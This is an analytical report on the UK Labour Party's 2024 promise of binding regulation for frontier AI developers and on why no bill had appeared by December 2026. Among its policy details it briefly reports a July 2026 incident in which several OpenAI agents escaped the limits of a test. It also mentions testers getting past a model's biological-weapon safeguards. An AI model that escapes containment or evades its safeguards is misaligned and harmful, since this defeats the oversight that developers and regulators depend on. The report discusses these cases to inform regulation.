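# Labour's promise of binding rules for frontier AI developers and its repeated postponement, 2023 to 2026

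## What did Labour promise, and what would count as keeping the promise?

In June 2024, three weeks before a general election, the British Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The promise is half a sentence on page 35 of the party's manifesto, *Change* (2024), and its stated aim is the "safe development and use" of such models. The other half of the sentence promises a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes, which a government could introduce through criminal law without regulating AI developers.

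Labour won the election on 4 July 2024. By 6 December 2026 it had governed for twenty-nine months, first under Keir Starmer and then under Andy Burnham, without introducing a bill to regulate frontier AI developers. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the country still had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier models. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that he opposed such a law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

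Labour set no date for the regulation in its manifesto, though ten pages later it promised employment legislation "within 100 days". Strictly speaking, Labour has until the end of the Parliament to keep the AI promise, and the next election need not come before August 2029. Whether Labour can still do so depends on how the promise is interpreted.

### The wording

"Binding" is the firmest word in the promise. A binding rule is a legal duty with a penalty for the company that breaches it. The word doesn't specify who would enforce the duty or how heavy the penalty would be, but another round of pledges, however detailed, would not meet it. Labour wrote "regulation" here and "legislation" in the passage on employment, but the difference is probably small in practice. "Regulation" might include rules made under existing powers, but in 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee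 found, among other gaps, that there was no statutory power to gain access to a model or to halt its deployment, so new duties of that kind would need an act of Parliament.

The commitments in place in 2024 were voluntary. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, leading developers described the steps they were taking to make their models safe and promised to share the most powerful ones with governments for testing. More promises followed in 2024. No law backs them, so a company that drops one risks its reputation but not a fine. According to *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke from the time of the election, Labour intended to write these commitments into law and make frontier developers release their safety data.

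The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, does the testing. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Starmer's government renamed it in February 2025. It has more than 100 technical specialists, according to a ministerial statement by Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. They examine advanced models for dangerous abilities, and Constantin reported that they recently found two OpenAI tools had broken the institute's hardest hacking test. But AISI is not a regulator, and it sees models because developers choose to show them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that this voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

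"The most powerful AI models" corresponds roughly to what officials called frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The definition in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) covers models that handle many kinds of work and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". That standard rises as models improve, and a model at the frontier when Labour wrote its manifesto was far behind it by the end of 2026. A statute needs a threshold that companies can check themselves against, such as the computing power used in training or a score on a test of dangerous abilities, and it needs somebody with the power to change that threshold. Labour's manifesto offered neither. It is also unclear whether specialised models count. The department put "highly capable narrow AI",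 such as a model with superhuman abilities in one area of biology, in a separate category, though anyone worried about biological weapons might well call such a model powerful.

Labour named no companies either, and Akin's *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024) noted that nobody had confirmed which ones the "handful" included. The obvious candidates were four that the Conservative government had cited as supporters of its own approach: Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, the phrase excludes start-ups and businesses that only use AI. Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* drew the contrast with the European Union's AI Act, which is far broader.

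The promise also mostly concerns foreign companies. Companies with headquarters in the United States and China develop the majority of the most advanced models, and the MPs on the committee described them as beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach. The committee's Labour chair, Liam Byrne, nevertheless argues that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. In December 2026 Reynolds worried that Britain could lose access to these companies' models if it passed a law, but the difficulty of regulating foreign companies already existed when Labour made the promise.

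The promise's aim, "safe development and use", is wider than its means. Development includes the training and testing a company does before it releases a model. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to Narayan, opens with an incident in July 2026 in which several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a test. A law that applied only from release would not cover such an incident.

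"Use" is harder to interpret. Hospitals, banks and fraudsters all use models, but the promised rules would apply only to developers. The natural reading is that developers would have to build models that are hard to misuse, while other authorities dealt with the users, but Labour did not say so. Nor did it say how safe models would have to be. More than two years later, the lack of any definition of acceptable harm was the first of the ten gaps that the MPs listed.

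### The arrangement Labour inherited

The Conservatives had chosen to regulate the uses of AI and to leave the technology itself alone. In a white paper of March 2023, a formal statement of policy, they set out five principles:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

Existing regulators were to interpret these principles within their own fields. The Information Commissioner's Office, for example, would do so for personal data, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency for medical devices. No statute required regulators to apply the principles, which ministers thought kept the system adaptable. Ministers asked regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024 and offered £10 million to build regulators' expertise.

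The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledged in February 2024 that general-purpose models fit this scheme badly. A medical regulator can judge a system that reads scans, but no single regulator is responsible for a model that also writes software and explains chemistry. The model's developer also makes many of the choices that affect its safety before any of those uses begins. For developers, the government relied on voluntary commitments and AISI's testing, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explained before the election. The largest companies therefore had no obligations on the safety of the models themselves beyond their own promises.

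Sunak accepted in November 2023 that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary one day, but he thought it was time to move quickly without laws, according to LBC's *Labour commits to introducing AI regulation for tech giants* (2024). Three months later his Conservative government published a case for targeted binding requirements on the small number of organisations developing the most capable general-purpose systems, and said it would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". So the two parties differed less over whether to bind these companies than over when. Labour held that the time had come. Without that urgency, its policy is hard to tell apart from the Conservatives', which makes the missing date in its manifesto matter more.

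The inherited arrangement was still in place well into Labour's term. In a January 2026 written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) responded to a question about new safeguards by listing existing rules on data protection, competition, equality and online safety, and pointing to AISI's work.

Seven politicians recur in what followed:

- Keir Starmer, Labour leader at the 2024 election and prime minister from July 2024 until 2026.
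- Andy Burnham, his successor as prime minister in 2026. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, he called on nations to agree that humans must always control AI.
- Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman before the election and technology secretary from July 2024 to September 2025.
- Liz Kendall, technology secretary from September 2025.
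- Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, science minister from July 2024.
- Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister from September 2025 and, by September 2026, minister for AI with a right to attend Cabinet.
- Jonathan Reynolds, business secretary from July 2024 to September 2025 and again by July 2026.

Kyle and Kendall ran the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Burnham's government abolished it in 2026, and Narayan's post now belongs to both the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

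### How a promise becomes law

A manifesto is not legally enforceable, but it carries some weight in Parliament. Under the Salisbury convention, the unelected House of Lords does not vote down a government bill at second reading if the bill fulfils a manifesto promise.

A government usually gives the first public sign that it means to act in the King's Speech, which opens each session of Parliament. The monarch reads the speech, but ministers write it to list the laws they plan for that session. Including a law only states an intention. Labour's first King's Speech, in July 2024, contained a line about requirements on developers of powerful AI models, but the law firm Bird & Bird found nothing in the speech or its briefing notes about what those requirements would be.

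The next step for a new system of regulation is normally a consultation, in which the government publishes its proposals and invites comment. This can be slow. The Conservatives gave the public 12 weeks to respond to their March 2023 white paper and published their reply in February 2024, more than ten months after the white paper.

A bill then enters Parliament at first reading, a formality without debate. MPs debate its principle at second reading and go through its clauses in committee, and after further stages the House of Lords does much the same. Once both Houses agree on the wording, the monarch gives Royal Assent and the bill becomes an act. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a separate measure to protect essential services, gives an idea of the pace. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) dates its first reading to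 12 November 2025 and its second to 6 January 2026. Narayan was still referring to it as a bill on 12 October 2026, eleven months after its first reading.

Even after an act passes, its duties may not apply immediately. Parliament often leaves the detail to secondary legislation, which ministers make later under powers in the act, and many duties begin only once ministers or a regulator have supplied it. The Online Safety Act received Royal Assent in October 2023, and its first main duties on illegal content became enforceable in March 2025. A law on frontier AI would probably depend heavily on secondary legislation, since its threshold would have to change as the technology develops.

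A bill that misses one session usually waits for the next because parliamentary time is scarce and ministers allocate most of it in advance. The government can add a bill mid-session, and does in an emergency, but a long and contested one would displace other business. An unfinished bill can be carried over to the next session, as the cyber bill was after the 2024–26 session, but a bill that has not been introduced must compete for a place again. In January 2026 a speaker in the House of Lords complained, in a debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, that the session was nearly over and the promised AI rules had yet to appear.

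### Four levels of delivery

Between the manifesto and a working law there is room for plenty of activity that resembles progress. Four levels help to sort it:

1. Consultation published. The government has printed proposals for duties on the developers of the most powerful models and asked for views. A consultation on some other AI question, such as copyright, does not count.
2. Bill introduced. A government bill containing those duties has had its first reading, so anyone can read the text.
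3. Act passed. The bill has received Royal Assent.
4. Duties in force. A developer that fails to do what the act requires is breaking the law and faces a penalty.

Only the fourth level fully satisfies the word "binding". A generous judge might accept the third if ministers had fixed a date for the duties to begin. The second matches the manifesto's verb, "introducing", but little else, because a government that introduced a bill and let it die would have regulated nobody. Speeches, new voluntary agreements and extra money for AISI may be useful, but they do not count here. A private member's bill, which an individual MP or peer brings, would count only if it became law. A clause in a bill on another subject can count if it places duties on the developers.

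By 6 December 2026 Labour had not reached the second level, and time was getting short. If ministers opened a consultation in January 2027 and took as long to respond as the government did after the 2023 white paper, their response would come around November 2027. If they then introduced a bill immediately and it moved no faster than the cyber bill, it would still not have received Royal Assent by October 2028. That would leave at most ten months before the election to finish passing the bill and write the secondary legislation.

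## How did the promise reach the manifesto and the first King's Speech?

The promise began as a much stricter proposal than the half-sentence that appeared in Labour's manifesto. In early June 2023, about a year before the election campaign, Lucy Powell, then Labour's shadow culture secretary, suggested to the Guardian that companies should need a licence to build advanced AI. Fox News' *Experts warn artificial intelligence could lead to 'extinction'* covered the interview at the time and quoted her comparison with medicine and nuclear power, which British public bodies regulate tightly.

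A licence would have been the strictest control that Labour floated in these years. It requires a developer to get the regulator's permission before starting work, whereas a duty to report only requires the developer to tell the government what it is doing.

Powell was concerned that nobody regulated how companies built, managed or controlled large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, even though one model could be used in many different products. She wanted the state to regulate development instead of banning particular technologies. She listed bias, discrimination and surveillance as harms, which are very different from the weapons and terrorism that Labour would mention by the end of the year.

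Powell had not worked out the details. The Spectator's *Labour’s AI attack strategy comes unstuck* (2023) recounts a BBC radio interview that week in which Sarah Montague asked her how the system would work. Powell replied that she didn't have "all the answers" and would quickly gather a group of people to draw up guard rails. An arm's-length body, which ministers do not run from day to day, might issue the licences. She did not say which models would need one, or what a company would have to prove to get it. The Spectator complained that Labour kept promising to do things better without analysing the problem, and on this subject that seems fair.

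A week later, on 13 June, Keir Starmer spoke at London Tech Week, an industry conference. Tech Monitor quoted him calling for "an overarching regulatory framework of some sort", broader than the principles the Conservative government had proposed. *Starmer says UK needs to be prepared for ‘rapid change’ with AI* (Hughes, 2023) reported him saying that Britain had only "piecemeal, sector-by-sector regulation" in fields such as medicine, law and finance. He also said that "foundation AI needs regulation", referring to the large general models that other companies build their products on.

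An overarching regulatory framework would cover banks, hospitals and employers that use AI, while rules for foundation models would cover only the few companies that make them. Starmer seemed to want both, but only the rules for foundation models made it into the manifesto.

It is less clear whether Starmer also wanted licences. Tech Monitor suggested that his plans could include a licensing regime, but did not quote him saying so, and neither did Hughes or Computer Weekly's *London Tech Week*, which concentrated on his worries about employment. He thought that AI could badly damage financial and creative services, two of the country's strongest industries, and that people might feel the effects within 12 to 18 months. He argued for moving quickly because of jobs and misinformation. Asked about a threat like the one in the film *Terminator 2*, he said he tended to be "much more grounded than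 that".

### Kyle's requirements for frontier companies

By November 2023 Peter Kyle was the party's technology spokesman, and Labour's proposals had become narrower and more precise. He set them out on 2 November, the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology* (2023) lists three requirements for companies working on frontier AI:

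- They would report their intention to train any model beyond certain capabilities.
- They would test models for safety under independent oversight.
- They would protect their information securely.

The first requirement would have given the government notice of a powerful model before it existed. It would also have been hard to draft, because nobody can measure what an untrained model can do, and Kyle did not say where the threshold would be.

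LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023) described companies carrying out safety tests "strengthened by independent oversight", which suggests that the companies would still have run the tests and an outsider would have checked the work. Kyle did not name the outsider, although the government had just announced its AI Safety Institute. The third requirement presumably concerned theft. Anyone who steals a trained model's files can run it without the developer's safeguards, so the developer's tests and monitoring offer little protection after a theft.

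The proposal no longer included licensing. Companies would have had to report their plans, but neither account mentions a government power to reject those plans.

Kyle complained that the United States and the European Union were overtaking Britain with "real safeguards". His list looks much like the executive order President Joe Biden signed three days earlier, which told developers of the largest models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the US government. Labour was asking for roughly what Biden had just ordered, so Kyle could present Rishi Sunak's refusal to rush as a failure to keep up.

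The manifesto's wording also dates from that day, when Kyle promised to "urgently" bring in binding regulation for a "small group of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The manifesto, published the following June, changed "small group" to "handful" and dropped "urgently". It also left out Kyle's list of dangers, which ranged from misinformation and election interference to terrorists building weapons, and referred only to safe development and use.

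In early February 2024 Kyle added another duty. Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing* reported that he told the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg, "We will move from a voluntary code to a statutory code." The voluntary code was the set of promises developers had made at Bletchley. A statutory code would require them to hand over all their test data and tell the government what they were testing for.

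The second half of that duty matters as much as the first. A company that never checks whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon will have no bad results to hand over, but an official who knows what the company tested for can see that this check is missing.

Kyle spoke of companies "releasing" the data, which could mean publishing it. Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data* interpreted this as sharing it with government officials, which fits his explanation that the results would help the AI Safety Institute reassure the public. Computing and Silicon UK both repeated the earlier demands for notice before training and independent oversight of tests. Neither mentioned information security, which is also absent from reports of Kyle's later statements.

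Kyle argued for the code by pointing to social media, where he thought legislators and regulators had been "behind the curve", and said Labour would not repeat that mistake with AI. The mother of Brianna Ghey, a murdered teenager, had just called for tighter controls on social media for under-16s. The comparison with social media was probably easier to make on a Sunday morning programme than an argument about terrorists and weapons. It also gave voters a reason to expect action on chatbots and deepfakes, which a law aimed at a handful of frontier developers might do little to address.

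Kyle was in Washington by then, starting a week of meetings with American officials and technology companies. The companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, so he would meet most of the businesses that his code would bind. He said that Labour wanted to "unleash innovation" and give companies the certainty to invest. Andrew Griffith, the Conservative science minister, responded that Labour had no plan for balancing safety against growth. Tim Wright, a technology partner at the law firm Fladgate, told Computing that the proposals seemed "laudable at first blush" but needed a lot more work to avoid discouraging investment.

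### Officials were exploring the same idea

Officials in Sunak's government were also thinking about this kind of law. On 15 April 2024 the Financial Times reported that they were "exploring moving on regulation for the most powerful AI models", according to *The future of UK AI regulation* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Kennedys. The government had argued in February for binding requirements at some later date, and the report suggested that civil servants had begun to consider what those might be.

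Accounts of how far the Conservatives got with AI legislation are mostly second-hand. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing, in *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* (2024), mentioned persistent rumours of a Conservative law that would make the developers' voluntary commitments mandatory, which is close to what Kyle had proposed on the BBC. Osborne Clarke said in June that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had been working on AI legislation for some time, though its scope was unclear. Davies (2024) wrote in *King's Speech* that the Conservatives had announced an ambitious AI bill. That is almost certainly a mistake. They seem to have explored a law, but their manifesto of June 2024 made no reference to new legislation on AI safety.

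Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, cited a Politico report that civil servants in DSIT had started drafting legislation for Labour before the election. If that was right, Kyle had at least some preparation to build on when he became secretary of state.

### What reached the manifesto

On 12 June 2024, the day before Labour published its manifesto, Kyle returned to the subject at London Tech Week, saying that a Labour government would keep the AI Safety Institute and "put it on a statutory footing" (Davies, 2024, *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety*). The institute was part of DSIT, so a minister could have closed it or changed its work without asking Parliament. An act would make that harder, but would not by itself let the institute demand access to a model.

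Kyle also repeated that the law would make frontier developers release their safety data. But he now described its purpose modestly, as writing into law "the standards that are already in the voluntary code". Labour wanted to keep the code intact while making sure that companies followed it and that new entrants to the market would face the same rules.

The code had grown since Bletchley. UKTN's *AI bill expected in Starmer’s first King’s Speech in shift from Sunak* (2024) noted that 16 companies, including OpenAI and Amazon, had signed up to further safety standards in May 2024. These were the commitments of the second AI summit, in Seoul. Transformer expected Labour's law to formalise them by requiring companies to write and follow policies for handling the dangers of more capable models, and to test for dangerous abilities. It also thought it "a pretty safe bet" that companies would lobby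 hard to weaken whatever the government proposed.

The companies had already agreed to the code, so the June version was easier to defend to industry than the November 2023 version, which started from Labour's own list of demands. The June version may also have been less ambitious, depending on how much of that list Kyle still had in mind.

The table follows each proposal to the manifesto.

| Proposal | Who made it, and when | In the manifesto |
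|---|---|---|
| Licence to build advanced models | Powell, June 2023 | Absent |
| Overarching framework for AI | Starmer, June 2023 | Narrowed to developers of the most powerful models |
| Binding rules for a few companies | Kyle, November 2023 | Kept |
| Notice before training | Kyle, November 2023 and February 2024 | Absent |
| Independent oversight of safety tests | Kyle, November 2023 and February 2024 | Absent |
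| Information security | Kyle, November 2023 | Absent |
| Duty to hand over test data | Kyle, February and June 2024 | Absent |
| AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing | Kyle, June 2024 | Absent |

A proposal's absence from the manifesto doesn't show that Labour had abandoned it. Kyle had restated two of the missing proposals only the day before, and a manifesto covering the whole of government has little room for detail on test data. Part of Starmer's framework arguably survived in the promised Regulatory Innovation Office, which would work across all the sector regulators, though Osborne Clarke could not tell whether it would be responsible for making their approaches to AI consistent.

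Voters and MPs could hold Labour to "binding regulation", but not to independent oversight or notice before training, which the manifesto had not promised. A government could therefore pass a much weaker law than the one Kyle had described and still say it had kept its promise.

It is hard to know who decided what to leave out. Transformer repeated a report that Kirsty Innes of Labour Together, a think tank close to the party leadership, was "effectively writing the party's AI policy". It added that Faculty AI, a British AI company, had lent Kyle's office a member of staff to work on the subject. Neither shows that anyone weakened the manifesto, and a wish to keep it short would explain the omissions just as well.

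### The speech of 17 July 2024

Few people expected the new government to legislate on AI immediately. In June, Osborne Clarke had thought a bill was unlikely to be ready for the first King's Speech because laws on technology are hard to draft, and Politico had reported much the same. Just before the speech, the Financial Times reported that a bill was coming. UKTN, a technology news site, repeated the story on 16 July and said the bill would focus on the production of large language models. The Cabinet Office declined to comment. The industry body techUK later wrote in *The first King's Speech of the new Government* that it too had expected a bill, limited to frontier models.

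The King delivered the speech the next day. It contained one sentence on AI regulation, stating that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" in order "to place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models" (Prime Minister's Office, *The King's Speech 2024*, 2024).

Almost every part of this is softer than the manifesto. Labour had promised to introduce regulation, but now it would only "seek to establish" it. The word "appropriate" left open what kind of law the government wanted. "Binding regulation" became "requirements", which is perhaps the least important change, since requirements in an act of Parliament would be binding anyway. The handful of companies became "those working to develop" the models, so the speech no longer specified that the law would apply to only a few.

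The printed text also suggests that no AI bill was planned. The Prime Minister's Office put the name of a bill in bold type and brackets after most of the planned laws. The sentence before the one on AI says that the government "will legislate" on employment rights, and the Employment Rights Bill follows in brackets. No bill is named after the sentence on AI. This is not conclusive, because the passage on junk food advertising also lacks a bill name, but ministers said there that they would legislate, and they did not say so about AI. The contents page lists about 40 bills, some of them only drafts, and none is an AI bill.

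The briefing notes, which usually explain each bill, therefore had no entry on the subject. Starmer wrote in his introduction that the government would "harness the power of artificial intelligence as we look to strengthen safety frameworks". Osborne Clarke, in *What did the UK King's Speech contain for business?* (2024), counted this and the King's sentence as the only two mentions of AI, although its summary of the Product Safety and Metrology Bill includes a third, about risks from products that contain AI. TechCrunch, in *On AI, new UK gov't to work on appropriate rules*, presumed that Starmer's phrase about safety frameworks referred to the same bill. That bill dealt with the safety of goods on sale, not the training of frontier models. Bird & Bird guessed that Kyle's proposals from February might form part of the "requirements".

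Nover wrote in *From Sunak to Starmer* that the government had pulled a bill at the last minute for undisclosed reasons, but he gave no source. The Financial Times story makes it plausible that ministers considered including one, and an unnamed technology executive who spoke to the paper suspected that they had held back to avoid upsetting their "growth narrative". Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Nover that each department may get only so many bills in a session, and that the speech already included one on cyber security and another on data. Osborne Clarke thought that the text might not be finished. The government had been in office for less than two weeks, so a limit on bills or an unfinished text seems a likelier reason than the growth narrative, though none of these people claimed to know.

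Readers disagreed about how much the sentence committed the government to. UKTN's *King's Speech* (2024) said there was "not yet a firm commitment to a bill" but called the speech the first concrete step towards a new system of regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), which researches the effects of AI on society, welcomed it as confirmation that the government would seek to legislate within the Parliament, and its director, Gaia Marcus, wanted a bill as soon as practicable. But Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital told Coulter (2024), in *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models*, that AI labs would be "collectively breathing a sigh of relief".

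The sentence's position also caused some confusion. It came straight after the one on employment rights, and The Independent's *Labour announces host of new tech rules* described the speech's references to AI as being about avoiding conflict with workers' rights, though nothing in the sentence concerns workers. That a national newspaper mistook the subject of the law suggests ministers had not explained it very well.

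On 30 July, a junior technology minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, gave the House of Lords a firmer account. Hansard's *Tuesday 30th July 2024* (2024) records her citing a plan in the King's Speech to "establish legislation" with targeted requirements on "a handful of companies", after a public consultation. The same law would put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing. The King had not mentioned a handful of companies or the institute, and Jones omitted his words "seek to". She was in effect restoring part of Labour's pre-election position, but she did not mention any of the three requirements Kyle had announced during the Bletchley summit.

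## What would the law have required of AI developers?

Labour has not published a draft of the promised bill. Evidence of what it would have required comes from ministers' public statements and from what unnamed people told newspapers, and the two don't always agree.

### The narrow bill

On 31 July 2024 Peter Kyle assured technology executives that the law would not become a "Christmas tree bill", to which MPs and peers add measures of their own. *Computing* reported that it would do only two things, one of them being to make the companies' voluntary agreements legally binding. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, also drawing on press reports, said the other was to make AISI an arm's-length body.

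Kyle confirmed both parts himself, most fully when he gave evidence to MPs on 3 December 2024 (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). He told them that he was "merely putting" the existing code on a statutory footing, and that he wanted any companies listening to know he was not changing the level of regulation. Hersey (2024), in *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*, took this to mean that developers would face no tougher conditions on safety testing than they had already accepted.

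Kyle later asked the committee to correct the transcript to show that by "the voluntary code" he meant "the voluntary commitments agreed at the AI Safety Summits". The correction matters because the companies had made separate promises at Bletchley and Seoul, and Parliament had no single code to copy into law. A ministerial statement that Parliament published in early 2025 mentioned only the Seoul commitments as the basis for the law.

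At Seoul, each company promised to publish a safety framework, to decide for itself what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model it could not keep below that level. The companies also promised to assess models before release and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", including those by their "home governments". An American company's home government is the US government, so a law that copied the Seoul text would not have given AISI a right to test an American model.

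Press accounts nevertheless described such a right. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* and Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* both reported that companies would have had to provide their models to the institute for testing. Ministers were less consistent. Kyle told a Financial Times conference in November 2024 that the voluntary testing agreements worked but needed a legally binding element, Tech Monitor reported. On 21 November, his science minister, Patrick Vallance, promised the House of Lords binding requirements on a handful of companies, but when discussing mandatory safety testing he called the voluntary model "the correct one", according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). Two months later the government was still describing AISI's future statutory role as leading voluntary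 collaboration with developers, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

One way to reconcile these statements is to count the Bletchley promise of access for governments among the commitments that would become law. Testing would then have been compulsory without the companies having to accept anything new. Compulsory testing was probably in the plan, since Kyle was the senior minister and his correction referred to "summits" in the plural, but this is much less certain than the rest.

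Kyle was clearer about the institute's independence. He wanted to keep it out of "the rough and tumble of politics" by setting its long-term objectives in statute, where no minister, himself included, could interfere with them. He said it would work "with and alongside" the laboratories, and only on models they had not yet released. After release, responsibility would pass to the existing regulators in each field. Allison Gardner, a Labour MP on the committee, warned him that problems can be missed when one regulator hands over to another. It is unclear which regulator would have had to act if someone discovered a dangerous ability in a chatbot a month after its launch.

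Kyle did not mention two of his earlier proposals when he told the committee about the bill's main parts. These were that developers give notice before training and that they hand over test data, although data had been central to his February announcement.

It is also unclear how close the bill was to being finished. In early 2025 a senior Labour source told the Guardian that there were "no hard proposals in terms of what the legislation looks like", while another source said a bill had been ready before Christmas. Both could be right if officials had written a draft that ministers had not agreed to.

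Ministers also began to talk about regulating models further in the future. Vallance told the Lords in November 2024 that the law would focus on systems "coming tomorrow, not the ones we have today". The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), its response to a review by the technology investor Matt Clifford, referred to critical risks from "the next generation" of models. *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist* (Hersey, 2025) reports that by April 2025 Vallance was talking about artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, systems that would equal or surpass people at most intellectual work. A law limited to such systems might not have applied to any developer when it came into force. In June 2025 ministers replaced the narrow bill with plans for a comprehensive one that would also cover copyright.

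### Compulsory testing in 2026

Keir Starmer's government revived the idea of compulsory testing in its last months, but no bill followed. The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026, after Andy Burnham had taken over, that Starmer's government had been working on making pre-release testing mandatory.

A clear duty to submit models would have settled the disagreement between Kyle and Vallance, but not what test results would be used for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out this weakness in an American proposal. Developers would have to let CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, evaluate their models before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline the developer could go ahead. The requirement would therefore bind companies only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to evaluate models on time.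 A British law with the same two features would depend on AISI's budget in the same way.

### Five choices

Any law of this kind has to specify who is covered, what event triggers a duty, what the duty is, what happens if a company refuses to comply, and how the law applies to companies abroad. The table compares the British plan with two existing laws that do this, the European Union's AI Act as adopted in 2024 and California's SB 53 as signed in September 2025.

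| Choice | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Narrow bill, from statements and press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | A "handful" of companies; no threshold given |
| Trigger | Reaching the threshold, or knowing that a model will reach it | Mainly release of a model, or a serious incident | Apparently the approach of a release |
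| Duty | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, keep it secure | Publish safety information and report incidents; large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it | Keep the summit commitments; submit models to AISI (mainly from press reports) |
| Refusal | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation for large developers | Not given |
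| Companies abroad | Covered if they supply the EU market; most must appoint a representative there | Many large American developers are based in California | Not given |

The thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A company can estimate that number before training starts, so it knows whether the law will apply. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, though, because better methods let developers get the same abilities with less of it. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's and covers more models. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk, but the developer may argue that it does not, and the European Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

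California's revenue test exempts small companies from the heaviest duties. It counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a rich parent company cannot avoid those duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. But a well-funded start-up with no product on sale yet would fall below the threshold however powerful its model was. Labour's "handful" sounds closer to California's large developers than to the EU's wider group. Vallance's focus on future systems would need a different kind of threshold, based on what a model can do, and somebody would have to test each model to find out whether the law applied.

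The choice of trigger determines how early the government learns about a model. Under the EU's rule, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, which may be long before release. A duty that begins at release is simpler but doesn't cover what happens inside the company beforehand. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak controls on training, containment and internal use as a separate gap in British law. Lawyers could also dispute whether an upgraded model counts as a new one. In November 2024 Vallance praised an AISI report on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American company Anthropic had released under the same name as the original.

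The duty can be as light as publishing a policy or as heavy as proving to an official that a model is safe. Kyle's plan to write the commitments into law unchanged was towards the lighter end. Under the Seoul commitments a company defines intolerable risk for itself, so a cautious company would have taken on a stricter legal duty than a careless one. SB 53 has a similar weakness, since it penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues for mandatory testing before release but still thinks the Seoul principles could largely supply the safety requirements Britain needs. Most of the leading companies have already agreed to them, which is an advantage for a government worried about a fight with industry, but officials would be enforcing standards they had not set.

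A company might refuse to hand over its model, or it might hand it over and then reject what the testers found. A fine can deal with a refusal to cooperate, but a dispute about safety calls for a power to delay or stop a release, and for a court or regulator to decide who is right. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a model and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. Neither ministers nor press reports described anything comparable in the narrow bill.

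A law usually reaches a foreign company by regulating what the company does in the country or its market. Britain could require testing before a company offers a model to British customers. Vallance noted that leading AI companies have their European headquarters in London, which would give a court an entity in Britain to fine. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download is harder to reach, because British users can get a copy without the company selling them anything.

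### One model, two arrangements

Suppose a company in California trains a model with one trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, on 50 trillion tokens, the fragments of text it learns from. A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 10¹² × (5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁶ operations

The model's training compute is three times California's threshold and thirty times the EU's. Training it on only 5 trillion tokens would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. The company earns $2 billion a year, four times California's revenue threshold, and 5% of that comes from Britain.

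Suppose a company plans to launch a model in Britain on 1 June. Under the voluntary arrangement, it writes its own safety framework and decides whether to show AISI the model. It does so on 4 May, and three weeks later AISI reports that its testers can get past the safeguards meant to stop the model helping with a biological weapon. British law does not require the company to fix the problem or postpone the launch, so it may go ahead on 1 June anyway.

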